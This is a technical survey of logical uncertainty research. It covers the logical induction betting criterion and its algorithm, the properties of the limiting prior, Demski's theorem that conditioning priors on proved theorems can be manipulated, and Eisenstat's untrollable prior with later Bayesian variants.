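Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the nine possible first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 to add up to 1. Giving each digit 1/9 satisfies this, and so does giving 0.99 to the digit 7. Similarly, if a computation returns an error on a tenth of its inputs and there is no quick way to predict which, Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to settle on 1/10 as the probability of an error. The process that draws random programs may be particularly bad at learning such frequencies because, by the earlier argument, it cannot learn the bias of a coin.

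The algorithm that passes the Benford test has the opposite defect. It looks for the best reference class for each sentence separately, so it can give φ and ψ inconsistent probabilities even if a short proof connects them. The 2015 post listed a program with both properties as an open question, and "Inductive Coherence" still gave no way to reconcile the two approaches.

### The logical induction criterion

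*Logical Induction* obtains both properties from a single condition about betting. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which anyone can buy or sell shares that day. A theorem prover also produces a growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain every sentence with a PA proof of at most n symbols.

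A trader is a rule that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound (Definition 3.5.1). A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it (Definition 3.0.1).

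For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most 50 cents a day until the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. If it appears on day 20, the trader never risks more than $10, and its gains have no limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and that a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader who could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market.

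The logical induction criterion weakens the usual betting argument for coherence, which rules out any set of bets that is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner has not yet proved can always find such a set. The criterion covers only strategies that a program can find quickly, and it allows a limited total loss.

The amounts traded must also vary continuously with the prices, because of self-referential sentences. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the amounts vary continuously, a trader who switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, the price of the nth one on day n tends to 50 cents (Theorem 4.11.2), and it stays so close that no efficient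 trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

### What the criterion implies

The proofs of the main results describe traders who would profit if the prices lacked some good property. Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture kept moving between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever without owning more than one share. Since no trader can do this, the price of every sentence must converge (Theorem 4.1.1).

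Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down quickly but that have very long proofs. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait until the proof appeared, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and start again. The price of φₙ on day n therefore tends to $1 (Theorem 4.2.1), even if the proof appears thousands of years later. A similar argument shows that if a program can quickly write down several claims for each n, and PA proves that exactly one of them is true, then their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n (Theorem 4.5.1). These results and a more general one about sums of prices imply inductive coherence.

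The criterion also implies something like passing the Benford test. Suppose a sequence of provable or refutable sentences is true with frequency p, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p (Theorem 4.4.2). If the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 meet this condition with p = log₁₀ 2, the price of "the first digit is 1" tends to 30.1 cents. The betting criterion therefore gives both properties, because a reasoner loses money if it ignores either a provable relation or a frequency.

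Reasonable prices can still have a poor track record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and all are false if it is odd. Someone who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence probability 1/2. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences they have given 1/2 are true. A stronger result, Theorem 4.4.5, covers this case. It applies only to subsequences spread out enough for earlier answers to become known before the next prediction, and it implies that the price tends to 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict.

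### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that satisfies the criterion. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable one. To make such a list, it pairs each program with each polynomial and stops the program when it exceeds the time that the polynomial allows.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget.
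3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2⁻ⁿ from that day's trades, whichever sentences are true.

Step 4 relies on L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and it cannot profit from either. The program tries one list of fractions after another, looking for one close enough to these prices.

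A small example shows how the weights matter. Suppose there is one sentence and there are two traders. At price x, the first wants to buy 0.9 − x shares and the second wants to buy 0.3 − x, where a negative amount means selling. Adding up the weights of all its copies gives the first trader a weight of 1/2 and the second 1/4, so the combined trader wants to buy

1/2 × (0.9 − x) + 1/4 × (0.3 − x) = 0.525 − 0.75x

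shares. This is 0 when x = 0.7, so the price is 70 cents, which is closer to the estimate of the first trader. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.4. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first gains 6 cents and the second loses 12. A trader that keeps losing uses up its smaller budgets, and its copies with those budgets stop affecting prices.

The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days, so it does not exploit the market. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of them. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, because their weighted budgets add up to no more than that. The combined trader's gains would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no efficient trader exploits the prices (Theorem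 5.4.2).

### The limiting assignment as a prior

The price of every sentence converges, and the limits form a logical prior. For a logical inductor over PA, assuming PA is consistent, this prior has the following properties:

| Property of the limit | Theorem |
|---|---|
| It is coherent over PA | 4.1.2 |
| It is strongly non-dogmatic, giving positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute | 4.6.2 |
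| It gives positive probability to every theory that is consistent with PA and whose axioms a program can list | 4.6.3 |
| If PA does not refute φ, its probability is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ | 4.6.4 |
| On sequences of bits that PA says nothing about, it gives at least a constant fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff-Levin prior gives | 4.6.5 |

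The limit is also limit-computable, since a program outputs the prices that converge to it.

Non-dogmatism follows from another simple strategy. A trader with $1 buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. PA does not refute φ, so φ could always be true, and the possible value of the shares would have no upper limit.

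The lower bound in Theorem 4.6.4 is higher for sentences that are simpler to describe. A sentence that needs 30 bits has a lower bound 1,024 times smaller than one that needs 20. A very long sentence can still have a high lower bound if a short program prints it. The theorem does not specify the size of C, so it gives no usable figure for any particular conjecture.

The comparison with the Solomonoff-Levin prior holds in only one direction (Theorem 4.6.6). A logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of all complete extensions of PA. The Solomonoff-Levin prior does not, because otherwise a program could use approximations of the prior from below to produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. Conditioning the Solomonoff-Levin prior on more and more axioms of PA is therefore a poor way to reason about arithmetic.

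The limit does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. No coherent, limit-computable prior over PA can, and "PA is consistent" is again a sentence for which the condition fails. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" tends to $1 (Theorem 4.9.2). The price of "PA is consistent" tends to a limit below $1, because PA does not prove it. More generally, if a program never halts but PA cannot prove this, the price of "the program never halts" also tends to a limit below $1, while the price on day n of "the program does not halt within f(n) steps" tends to $1 (Theorem 4.10.3).

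A logical inductor's limit is not much better than Demski's prior, which is also coherent, limit-computable and strongly non-dogmatic. The improvement is in the prices it assigns before the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point, and say the main appeal is that beliefs become reasonable before proofs are found. Whether a process that changes its probabilities in this way should count as a prior is a separate question.

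The theorems constrain the prices of single conjectures much less than those of sequences of sentences. The price of the twin prime conjecture tends to $1 if PA proves it, to $0 if PA refutes it, and to something in between if PA does neither. No theorem specifies what the price should be on any given day. The criterion even allows the prices of all sentences to be 0 on day 23, because a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days (Theorem 4.6.1). Absurd beliefs about a theorem can therefore still last until its proof appears. The criterion does rule out making such errors forever along a sequence that a program can quickly write down.

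### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on how one lists the traders and the possible prices. If the combined trader deals in 100 sentences, directly checking one list of prices means considering 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth values, and the program may have to check a great many lists. Considering fewer traders, such as only those that take time proportional to n², would make the algorithm faster, but it would miss more patterns.

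There is also no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to price a theorem close to $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day, later than the one calculated for that ε, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is not a theorem, its price converges to a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA (Proposition 5.5.1).

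This rules out a single bound that works for all sentences, but not good bounds for particular kinds of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time trades off against speed of convergence, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, an ability Savage had asked for in a theory of bounded reasoning.

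### Later bounded variants

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals with decisions. Its agent repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards. Efficiently computable hypotheses recommend options and predict the rewards. The agent has to keep testing each hypothesis and follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. Such an agent learns to value bets on pseudorandom events correctly, so it comes to assign a value of about 10 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is 7. The theory evaluates choices and does not assign a probability to every sentence, so it does not supply a logical prior.

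Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu considered individual claims in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They proposed looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it and outputs an estimate. It would treat two quantities as uncorrelated until an argument showed how they were related, and then revise its estimate. Hardy and Littlewood's estimate for twin primes follows this pattern, starting from independence and then correcting it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed coherence properties the estimator should have, but found no existing candidate that satisfied them.

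## Bayesian updating on proved theorems, 2016 to 2018

When a proof appears, a logical inductor searches for new prices that its traders cannot exploit, rather than conditioning on the theorem. The new prices may differ from the conditional probabilities implied by the old ones. A simpler design would start from a prior and condition on each theorem as its proof arrives.

### Judging the prior or the process

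On one view, a bounded reasoner's prior hardly matters. Its probabilities keep changing as it deduces more, so the prior's properties may reveal little about its later beliefs. Someone who holds this view would study the whole procedure, including the theorem prover, and ask what its probabilities converge to. Logical induction is a theory of this kind. On this view, conditions on ideal priors would serve mainly as quick tests of which ideas are worth turning into procedures.

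Other researchers wanted to rely more on the prior. Demski's *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* describes a flaw that he and Garrabrant found in all their proposals. A reasoner could learn a sentence in two ways, and they gave different results. Suppose a reasoner accepts "A implies B", and Demski's random process draws A, ¬A, B and ¬B with probability 1/4 each. Then A has probability 3/8 and B has 5/8. Conditioning on B raises A to 3/5. But if we add B to the starting axioms and run the process again, only the order of A and ¬A matters, and A gets 1/2. When a program that approximates the prior proves a sentence, it does something like adding that sentence to the axioms, rather than conditioning on it.

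Paul Christiano described a puzzle that results from this. Two reasoners share a prior and the axioms of PA, and both want to know whether a law is true. It is true, but PA cannot prove it. They have a machine that can check any instance of the law but takes longer for larger numbers. The weaker reasoner has proved no instances, so it can condition on each result and grow more confident. The stronger one has already proved the first million instances, so it learns nothing until the machine checks instances beyond those. Its extra computing power seems to have left it worse off. The puzzle would disappear if proving an instance raised the law's probability as much as observing it does, but Demski says this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

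A prior is also useful for making decisions. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* takes an example from Vladimir Slepnev in which a reliable predictor commits to a rule and then computes the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks for $100. If it is 1, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. Before anyone computes the digit, a plan to pay is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. Someone who already knows that the digit is 0 sees only a loss of $100. To keep to the plan it would have made beforehand, a reasoner must still be able to consult its earlier probabilities, including those of claims it has since refuted.

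### How implications move a probability

The most ignorant prior treats every sentence as an independent coin toss. *The Two-Update Problem Part 2* shows what happens when a reasoner conditions this prior on theorems. Let A and B₁, …, Bₙ have independent even chances, and let the reasoner learn that A implies each of the Bs. If A is true, all the Bs must be true, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If A is false, the implications hold automatically. The new probability of A is therefore

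(1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ) / (1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ + 1/2) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

which is 1/3 after one theorem and 1/33 after five. Theorems of the form "Bᵢ implies A" have the opposite effect. One of them raises A to 2/3, and five raise it to 32/33.

"A implies (A or B)" is a theorem for every sentence B. This prior treats "A or B" as a separate coin toss, so learning the theorem halves the odds of A. Learning "(A and B) implies A", which is also a theorem for every B, doubles them. There are infinitely many theorems of each kind, so if nobody ever proves or refutes A, the order in which the theorems arrive determines whether its probability goes to 0 or 1.

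Learning a surprising consequence of a claim can be a good reason to doubt it. The axiom of choice states that it is possible to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. It implies the Banach-Tarski theorem, which states that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less when they hear this. But a prior that treats "A or B" as unrelated to A is missing some elementary logic, and one might expect a better prior to be immune.

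### Demski's theorem

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski proved that much better priors have the same problem. "Trolling" is his word for choosing true theorems to show someone so as to manipulate their beliefs. A version that he credits mainly to Garrabrant makes three assumptions about P:

1. P is computable.
2. P is propositionally coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of coherence for everything that truth tables can establish. It may treat a sentence that begins with "for all" or "there is" as a single unit.
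3. P gives every theorem of PA a positive probability.

Then, for any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a presenter can bring P(x) as close to 0 or to 1 as they like by showing the reasoner suitable theorems of PA.

The proof relies on the fact that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. A small change to the proof that no coherent prior over PA is computable establishes this fact too. Instead of computing a probability, the program g runs the supposed always-halting program on the sentence "g outputs 1", and outputs 1 if and only if the answer is "no".

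A program can compute P(t | x) to within 0.1 for any sentence t and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Because it always halts, it must answer "no" to some theorem t or "yes" to some sentence c that PA refutes. In the first case, P(t | x) is at most 0.6. In the second, P(c | x) is at least 0.4, so P(¬c | x) is at most 0.6, and ¬c is a theorem. Some theorem therefore has a probability of at most 0.6 given x.

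The presenter shows the reasoner "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. If x is true, this amounts to t, and if x is false, it holds automatically. The odds of x therefore change from P(x)/P(¬x) to

P(x ∧ t)/P(¬x) = P(t | x) × P(x)/P(¬x)

which is at most 0.6 times what they were. The updated P still satisfies all three assumptions, so the presenter can repeat the step with a new theorem. Ten rounds are enough to bring x from even odds to below 0.01. To raise x, the presenter does the same to ¬x. Demski's version at least halves the odds each time, which two rounds here also achieve.

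The swings continue forever only if x's probability never reaches exactly 0 or 1. This is guaranteed if PA cannot decide x and P gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. Demski uses only the third assumption, but also supposes that a program can recognise when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. Some sentence's probability must then stay strictly between 0 and 1 forever, whatever theorems the presenter shows. Otherwise a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting for each sentence's probability to reach 0 or 1, which no program can do. The presenter can insert the extra theorems into any existing sequence of proofs, so that the sentence's probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again.

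Demski's original target was the prior he had constructed in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. A reasoner using it conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t, so that it treats a proof from someone else's theorem prover exactly like one of its own. The construction draws random sentences and keeps those that are consistent under GLS, a decidable provability logic that includes the principle that whatever PA proves is true.

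This prior has the same weakness. Let D be the sentence "PA does not refute x", with probability strictly between 0 and 1. An argument like the one above gives a theorem y for which "PA does not refute y" has probability at most 1/2 given D. The presenter then shows that PA proves "x implies y". If D is true, PA cannot refute y, because it would then also refute x, so at most half of D's probability remains. If D is false, PA refutes x and so proves that x implies anything, so ¬D keeps all its probability. The odds of D fall by at least half, and the probability of x falls too, because P(x) cannot exceed P(D).

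The manipulation affects more than sentences that PA can never decide, whose probabilities may not matter much to anyone. It also works on sentences that the reasoner will eventually prove or refute, and the reasoner's beliefs about them can be badly wrong until it does. Demski worried less about hostile presenters than about a reasoner whose own theorem prover happens to find proofs in a misleading order.

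One reader of the post asked what would happen if a proof of "not x implies t" always followed a proof of "x implies t". Together, these two theorems are equivalent to t, so the odds of x change by a factor of P(t | x)/P(t | ¬x), which is 1 if t is independent of x. The presenter's power thus comes partly from showing one implication and withholding the other. Despite the theorem, conditioning might still converge when proofs arrive in a sensible order, but Demski did not find a requirement on the order that would guarantee it.

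### Predicting the presenter

*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) sketches a proof that predicting the next theorem doesn't protect a reasoner from even a very simple presenter, who works through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, … of PA and shows "x implies yₙ" for each. Prediction might seem to help because seeing a theorem the reasoner already expected with near certainty should hardly change its beliefs.

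In the version without provability, the odds of x after n theorems are

P(x ∧ y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ)/P(¬x)

As n grows, the numerator tends to the probability that a complete theory drawn at random from P contains x and every theorem of PA. P is computable, so this probability must be 0. Otherwise a program that tosses coins would have a positive chance of producing a complete consistent extension of PA, which is impossible. The odds of x therefore go to 0 no matter how predictable the presenter is.

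This can happen even when the predictions are good, because they may not improve fast enough. Suppose that, given x and the earlier theorems, the reasoner gives yₙ probability n/(n + 1). Its confidence in the next theorem approaches 1, but the product of the first n probabilities is 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0, as it did for Laplace's rule.

A reasoner can defend itself by proving the theorems before the presenter shows them, as long as it doesn't change its search in response. The same problem then arises from the order in which its own search proves theorems.

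In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, written a month later, Demski concluded that he had been wrong to insist on conditioning. He had assumed that a reasoner can endorse its future beliefs only if they match its present conditional probabilities. A weaker form of trust may be enough:

P(φ | the reasoner's future probability for φ is p) = p

A reasoner can trust next year's calculations in this sense without knowing how each possible proof will affect them. The two kinds of endorsement coincide if the reasoner can predict exactly how it will respond to every proof, but a bounded reasoner usually can't. Accepting this kind of trust permits procedures such as logical induction, but it means giving up on a single prior that fixes all later beliefs in advance.

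### Eisenstat's prior

Demski had also tried to find a prior that would still work after conditioning. *The Two-Update Problem Part 3* describes random programs that write a truth value for every sentence and can revise each one a limited number of times. Such programs produce a consistent theory with positive probability, so conditioning on logic is well defined, but nobody had shown that a program can approximate the result.

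Sam Eisenstat found a simpler solution, which Demski presented in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It modifies Demski's 2012 prior in two ways. The process checks only for contradictions that truth tables can detect, and the order of the draws now has a meaning:

1. Fix a probability μ(S) of drawing each sentence S, with every μ(S) above 0.
2. Draw sentences one after another, discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones by truth tables alone.
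3. Treat the resulting list as the sentences that the presenter will show, in that order.
4. When the presenter shows t as sentence number n, condition on "sentence number n on the list is t".

The probability of S is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list. One of S and ¬S is certain to appear eventually. The last step is the important one because the reasoner conditions on what the presenter shows, not just on t being true.

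Suppose the sentences shown so far neither imply nor contradict A by truth tables. Then the next sentence on the list is A with probability at least μ(A), since discarding other sentences can only increase that probability. So the probability of A never falls below μ(A), whatever the presenter has shown. Likewise, the probability of ¬A never falls below μ(¬A), so the probability of A is at most 1 − μ(¬A).

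The implication example illustrates the difference. Let μ give 0.1 to each of A and ¬A, 0.2 to each of B₁ and ¬B₁, 0.1 to each of B₂ and ¬B₂, 0.05 to each of B₃ and ¬B₃, and so on, leaving out all other sentences to keep the arithmetic simple. After the presenter shows "A implies B₁", drawing A makes A true, while drawing ¬A or ¬B₁ makes it false. If B₁ comes first, A and ¬A are equally likely to come next. The remaining draws have no effect on A, so its probability is

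(0.1 + 0.2 × 1/2)/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1/3

| Implications shown | Probability of A, independent coin tosses | Probability of A, Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

"A implies Bₙ" counts against A only if ¬Bₙ appears before both A and ¬A. For large n this is very unlikely, so later implications barely change A's probability. Demski had written in *The Two-Update Problem Part 2* that a good prior should behave this way, changing less and less as more implications arrive.

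With Eisenstat's prior, adding an axiom and conditioning on the presenter's sentence are also the same operation, because once the first n sentences on the list are known, the process continues exactly as if they had been its starting axioms. A reasoner that treats its own proofs as sentences shown to it therefore responds in the same way to an instance it has proved and to one it has read off a machine, which answers Christiano's puzzle.

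### Convergence and coherence

Eisenstat proved that if the presenter shows an endless sequence of sentences that never contradict one another, the probability of every sentence converges. The bounds alone don't guarantee this, because they would allow the probability of A to oscillate forever between μ(A) and 1 − μ(¬A). The limit depends only on which sentences the presenter eventually shows, not on their order.

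To see why, take a sentence ψ that the presenter never settles, and a small margin ε. We can choose a finite set of sentences Φ, containing ψ and ¬ψ, large enough that the probability of drawing a sentence outside it is less than ε × μ(ψ). With probability above 1 − ε, the process then settles ψ before it draws a sentence from outside Φ. There are only finitely many ways to assign "true" and "false" to the sentences in Φ, so after some finite time the presenter has ruled out every assignment that they will ever rule out.

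If the process is run from two different times after this point with the same random draws, it accepts and rejects the same members of Φ in both runs, so ψ gets the same answer unless a sentence outside Φ comes up first. The two probabilities of ψ therefore differ by less than ε. The order in which sentences are shown doesn't matter because the combinations that the presenter eventually rules out depend only on the full set of sentences shown.

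The probabilities at every stage are propositionally coherent. If the presenter eventually shows every theorem of PA, their limit is also coherent over PA. This is because each theorem has probability 1 once the presenter has shown it, and once the presenter has shown that two sentences exclude each other, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

The limit is Demski's 2012 prior with PA as the starting axioms and μ as the grammar. If PA and some accepted sentences together refute S, then "the accepted sentences imply not S" is a theorem of PA. Once the presenter has shown this theorem, a truth table is enough to reject S. Conditioning Eisenstat's prior on theorems therefore approximates the 2012 prior. Like that prior, the limit is strongly non-dogmatic, depends on the grammar, and has trouble with statistical regularities.

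This is consistent with the proof that no coherent prior over PA is computable. After updating on finitely many theorems, the reasoner's probabilities are computable but still incoherent over PA. They become coherent only in the limit, which no program can compute.

### What the prior fails to learn

The bounds on A are weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. For the rest, the guarantee does not rule out a fall below 0.01. A reader of Demski's later presentation, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, called this a weaker form of trollability. The swings must eventually die out, but many large ones may come first. The reader found it especially unnatural that the bounds distinguish between instances of the same general claim, such as the cases in a proof by induction, which seem to deserve the same treatment.

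The bounds that protect a sentence's probability from a biased presenter also limit how far good evidence can raise it. In the numerical example, A can be read as a law and B₁, B₂, B₃, … as its instances. After many implications, A has a probability of about 0.20. If the presenter now shows that the instances are true one after another, the probability of A rises to 0.27 after one instance, 0.41 after three and 0.499 after ten. It never exceeds 0.5, because the only thing left undecided is whether the process draws A or ¬A first. If the reasoner conditioned on the truth of the instances instead, the probability of A would tend to 1.

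A reasoner using this prior never learns how the presenter chooses sentences either. Even after many sentences that follow an obvious pattern, it expects the next to be a random draw from μ. One participant in the discussion of the illustrated version called this a bit of a cheat. In the 2016 post, Demski had reported a suggestion that a reasoner should model how the presenter selects proofs, just as someone shown coloured balls should ask whether they were picked at random.

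A computable reasoner can follow this suggestion only up to a point. Suppose it trusts everything the presenter shows, and the presenter is running a program that lists the theorems of PA. If the reasoner ever gave "the presenter will follow this program forever" a probability above 0.6, it would have to give every theorem of PA a probability above 0.6, because the program eventually shows each one. Every refutable sentence would then have a probability below 0.4, and a program could use that gap to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* similarly concludes that a Bayesian who conditions on proofs must be uncomputable, be incoherent, or fail to become certain of some simple patterns.

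Logical inductors do much better here. They learn to assign high probability to theorems in a quickly computable sequence before those theorems are proved, and they learn the right frequencies for claims such as those about the first digits of powers of 3. Nothing similar is known for Eisenstat's prior. However, it converges to the same limit whatever the order of proofs, even an order that no program could produce. No theorem guarantees this for logical inductors. Demski still called logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty" in the illustrated version, but hoped that simple random processes like Eisenstat's would come to match more of its properties.

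### Computing it, and computing richer versions

A program can compute Eisenstat's prior to any accuracy, and we can say in advance how many draws it needs. If S and ¬S each have probability 1/1000 of coming up on a draw, the chance that neither has appeared after 5,000 draws is less than 1 in 20,000. Checking for contradictions is the slow part, since the known methods can take exponential time. The prior also assumes that the reasoner sees the answer to every such check, although people are often uncertain whether a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true.

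*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) is an attempt to add some of the missing learning. The obvious method is to draw programs that print lists of sentences, as the later version of Demski's prior does, so that a reasoner who has verified many sentences from one program comes to trust the rest. But a program may print S after any deadline we set, and until it does, we can't tell whether it ever will. So for some levels of accuracy, we can no longer bound the running time in advance.

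The post therefore replaces these lists with constraints, which are programs that read a finite list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. Propositional consistency is one constraint. Trust in a program q is another, which rejects any list containing both "q printed φ" and ¬φ. The new process keeps a pool of randomly drawn constraints and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a constraint, and add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far.
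2. Draw a sentence φ, and ask each constraint whether the list could continue with φ or with ¬φ.
3. Remove every constraint that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Choose between φ and ¬φ at random, in proportion to the total weight of the constraints that insist on each, and remove those that insisted on the other.

A constraint that the true theorems always obey should survive, while its rivals lose weight whenever they are wrong. The post gives informal arguments, but not proofs, that the process learns all such constraints and that a program can approximate it in a known time.

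Its author soon found that a constraint that catches only simple contradictions may allow a list to grow until adding either φ or ¬φ would violate it, at which point the process removes the constraint. A reasoner who looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that this will happen, and so expects a rule of logic that has held for every theorem so far to fail eventually. Requiring full propositional consistency avoids the problem, but brings back the exponential checks and the certainty about long formulas. The author suggested letting the process stop when neither φ nor ¬φ can be added, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. A program could reportedly still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds.
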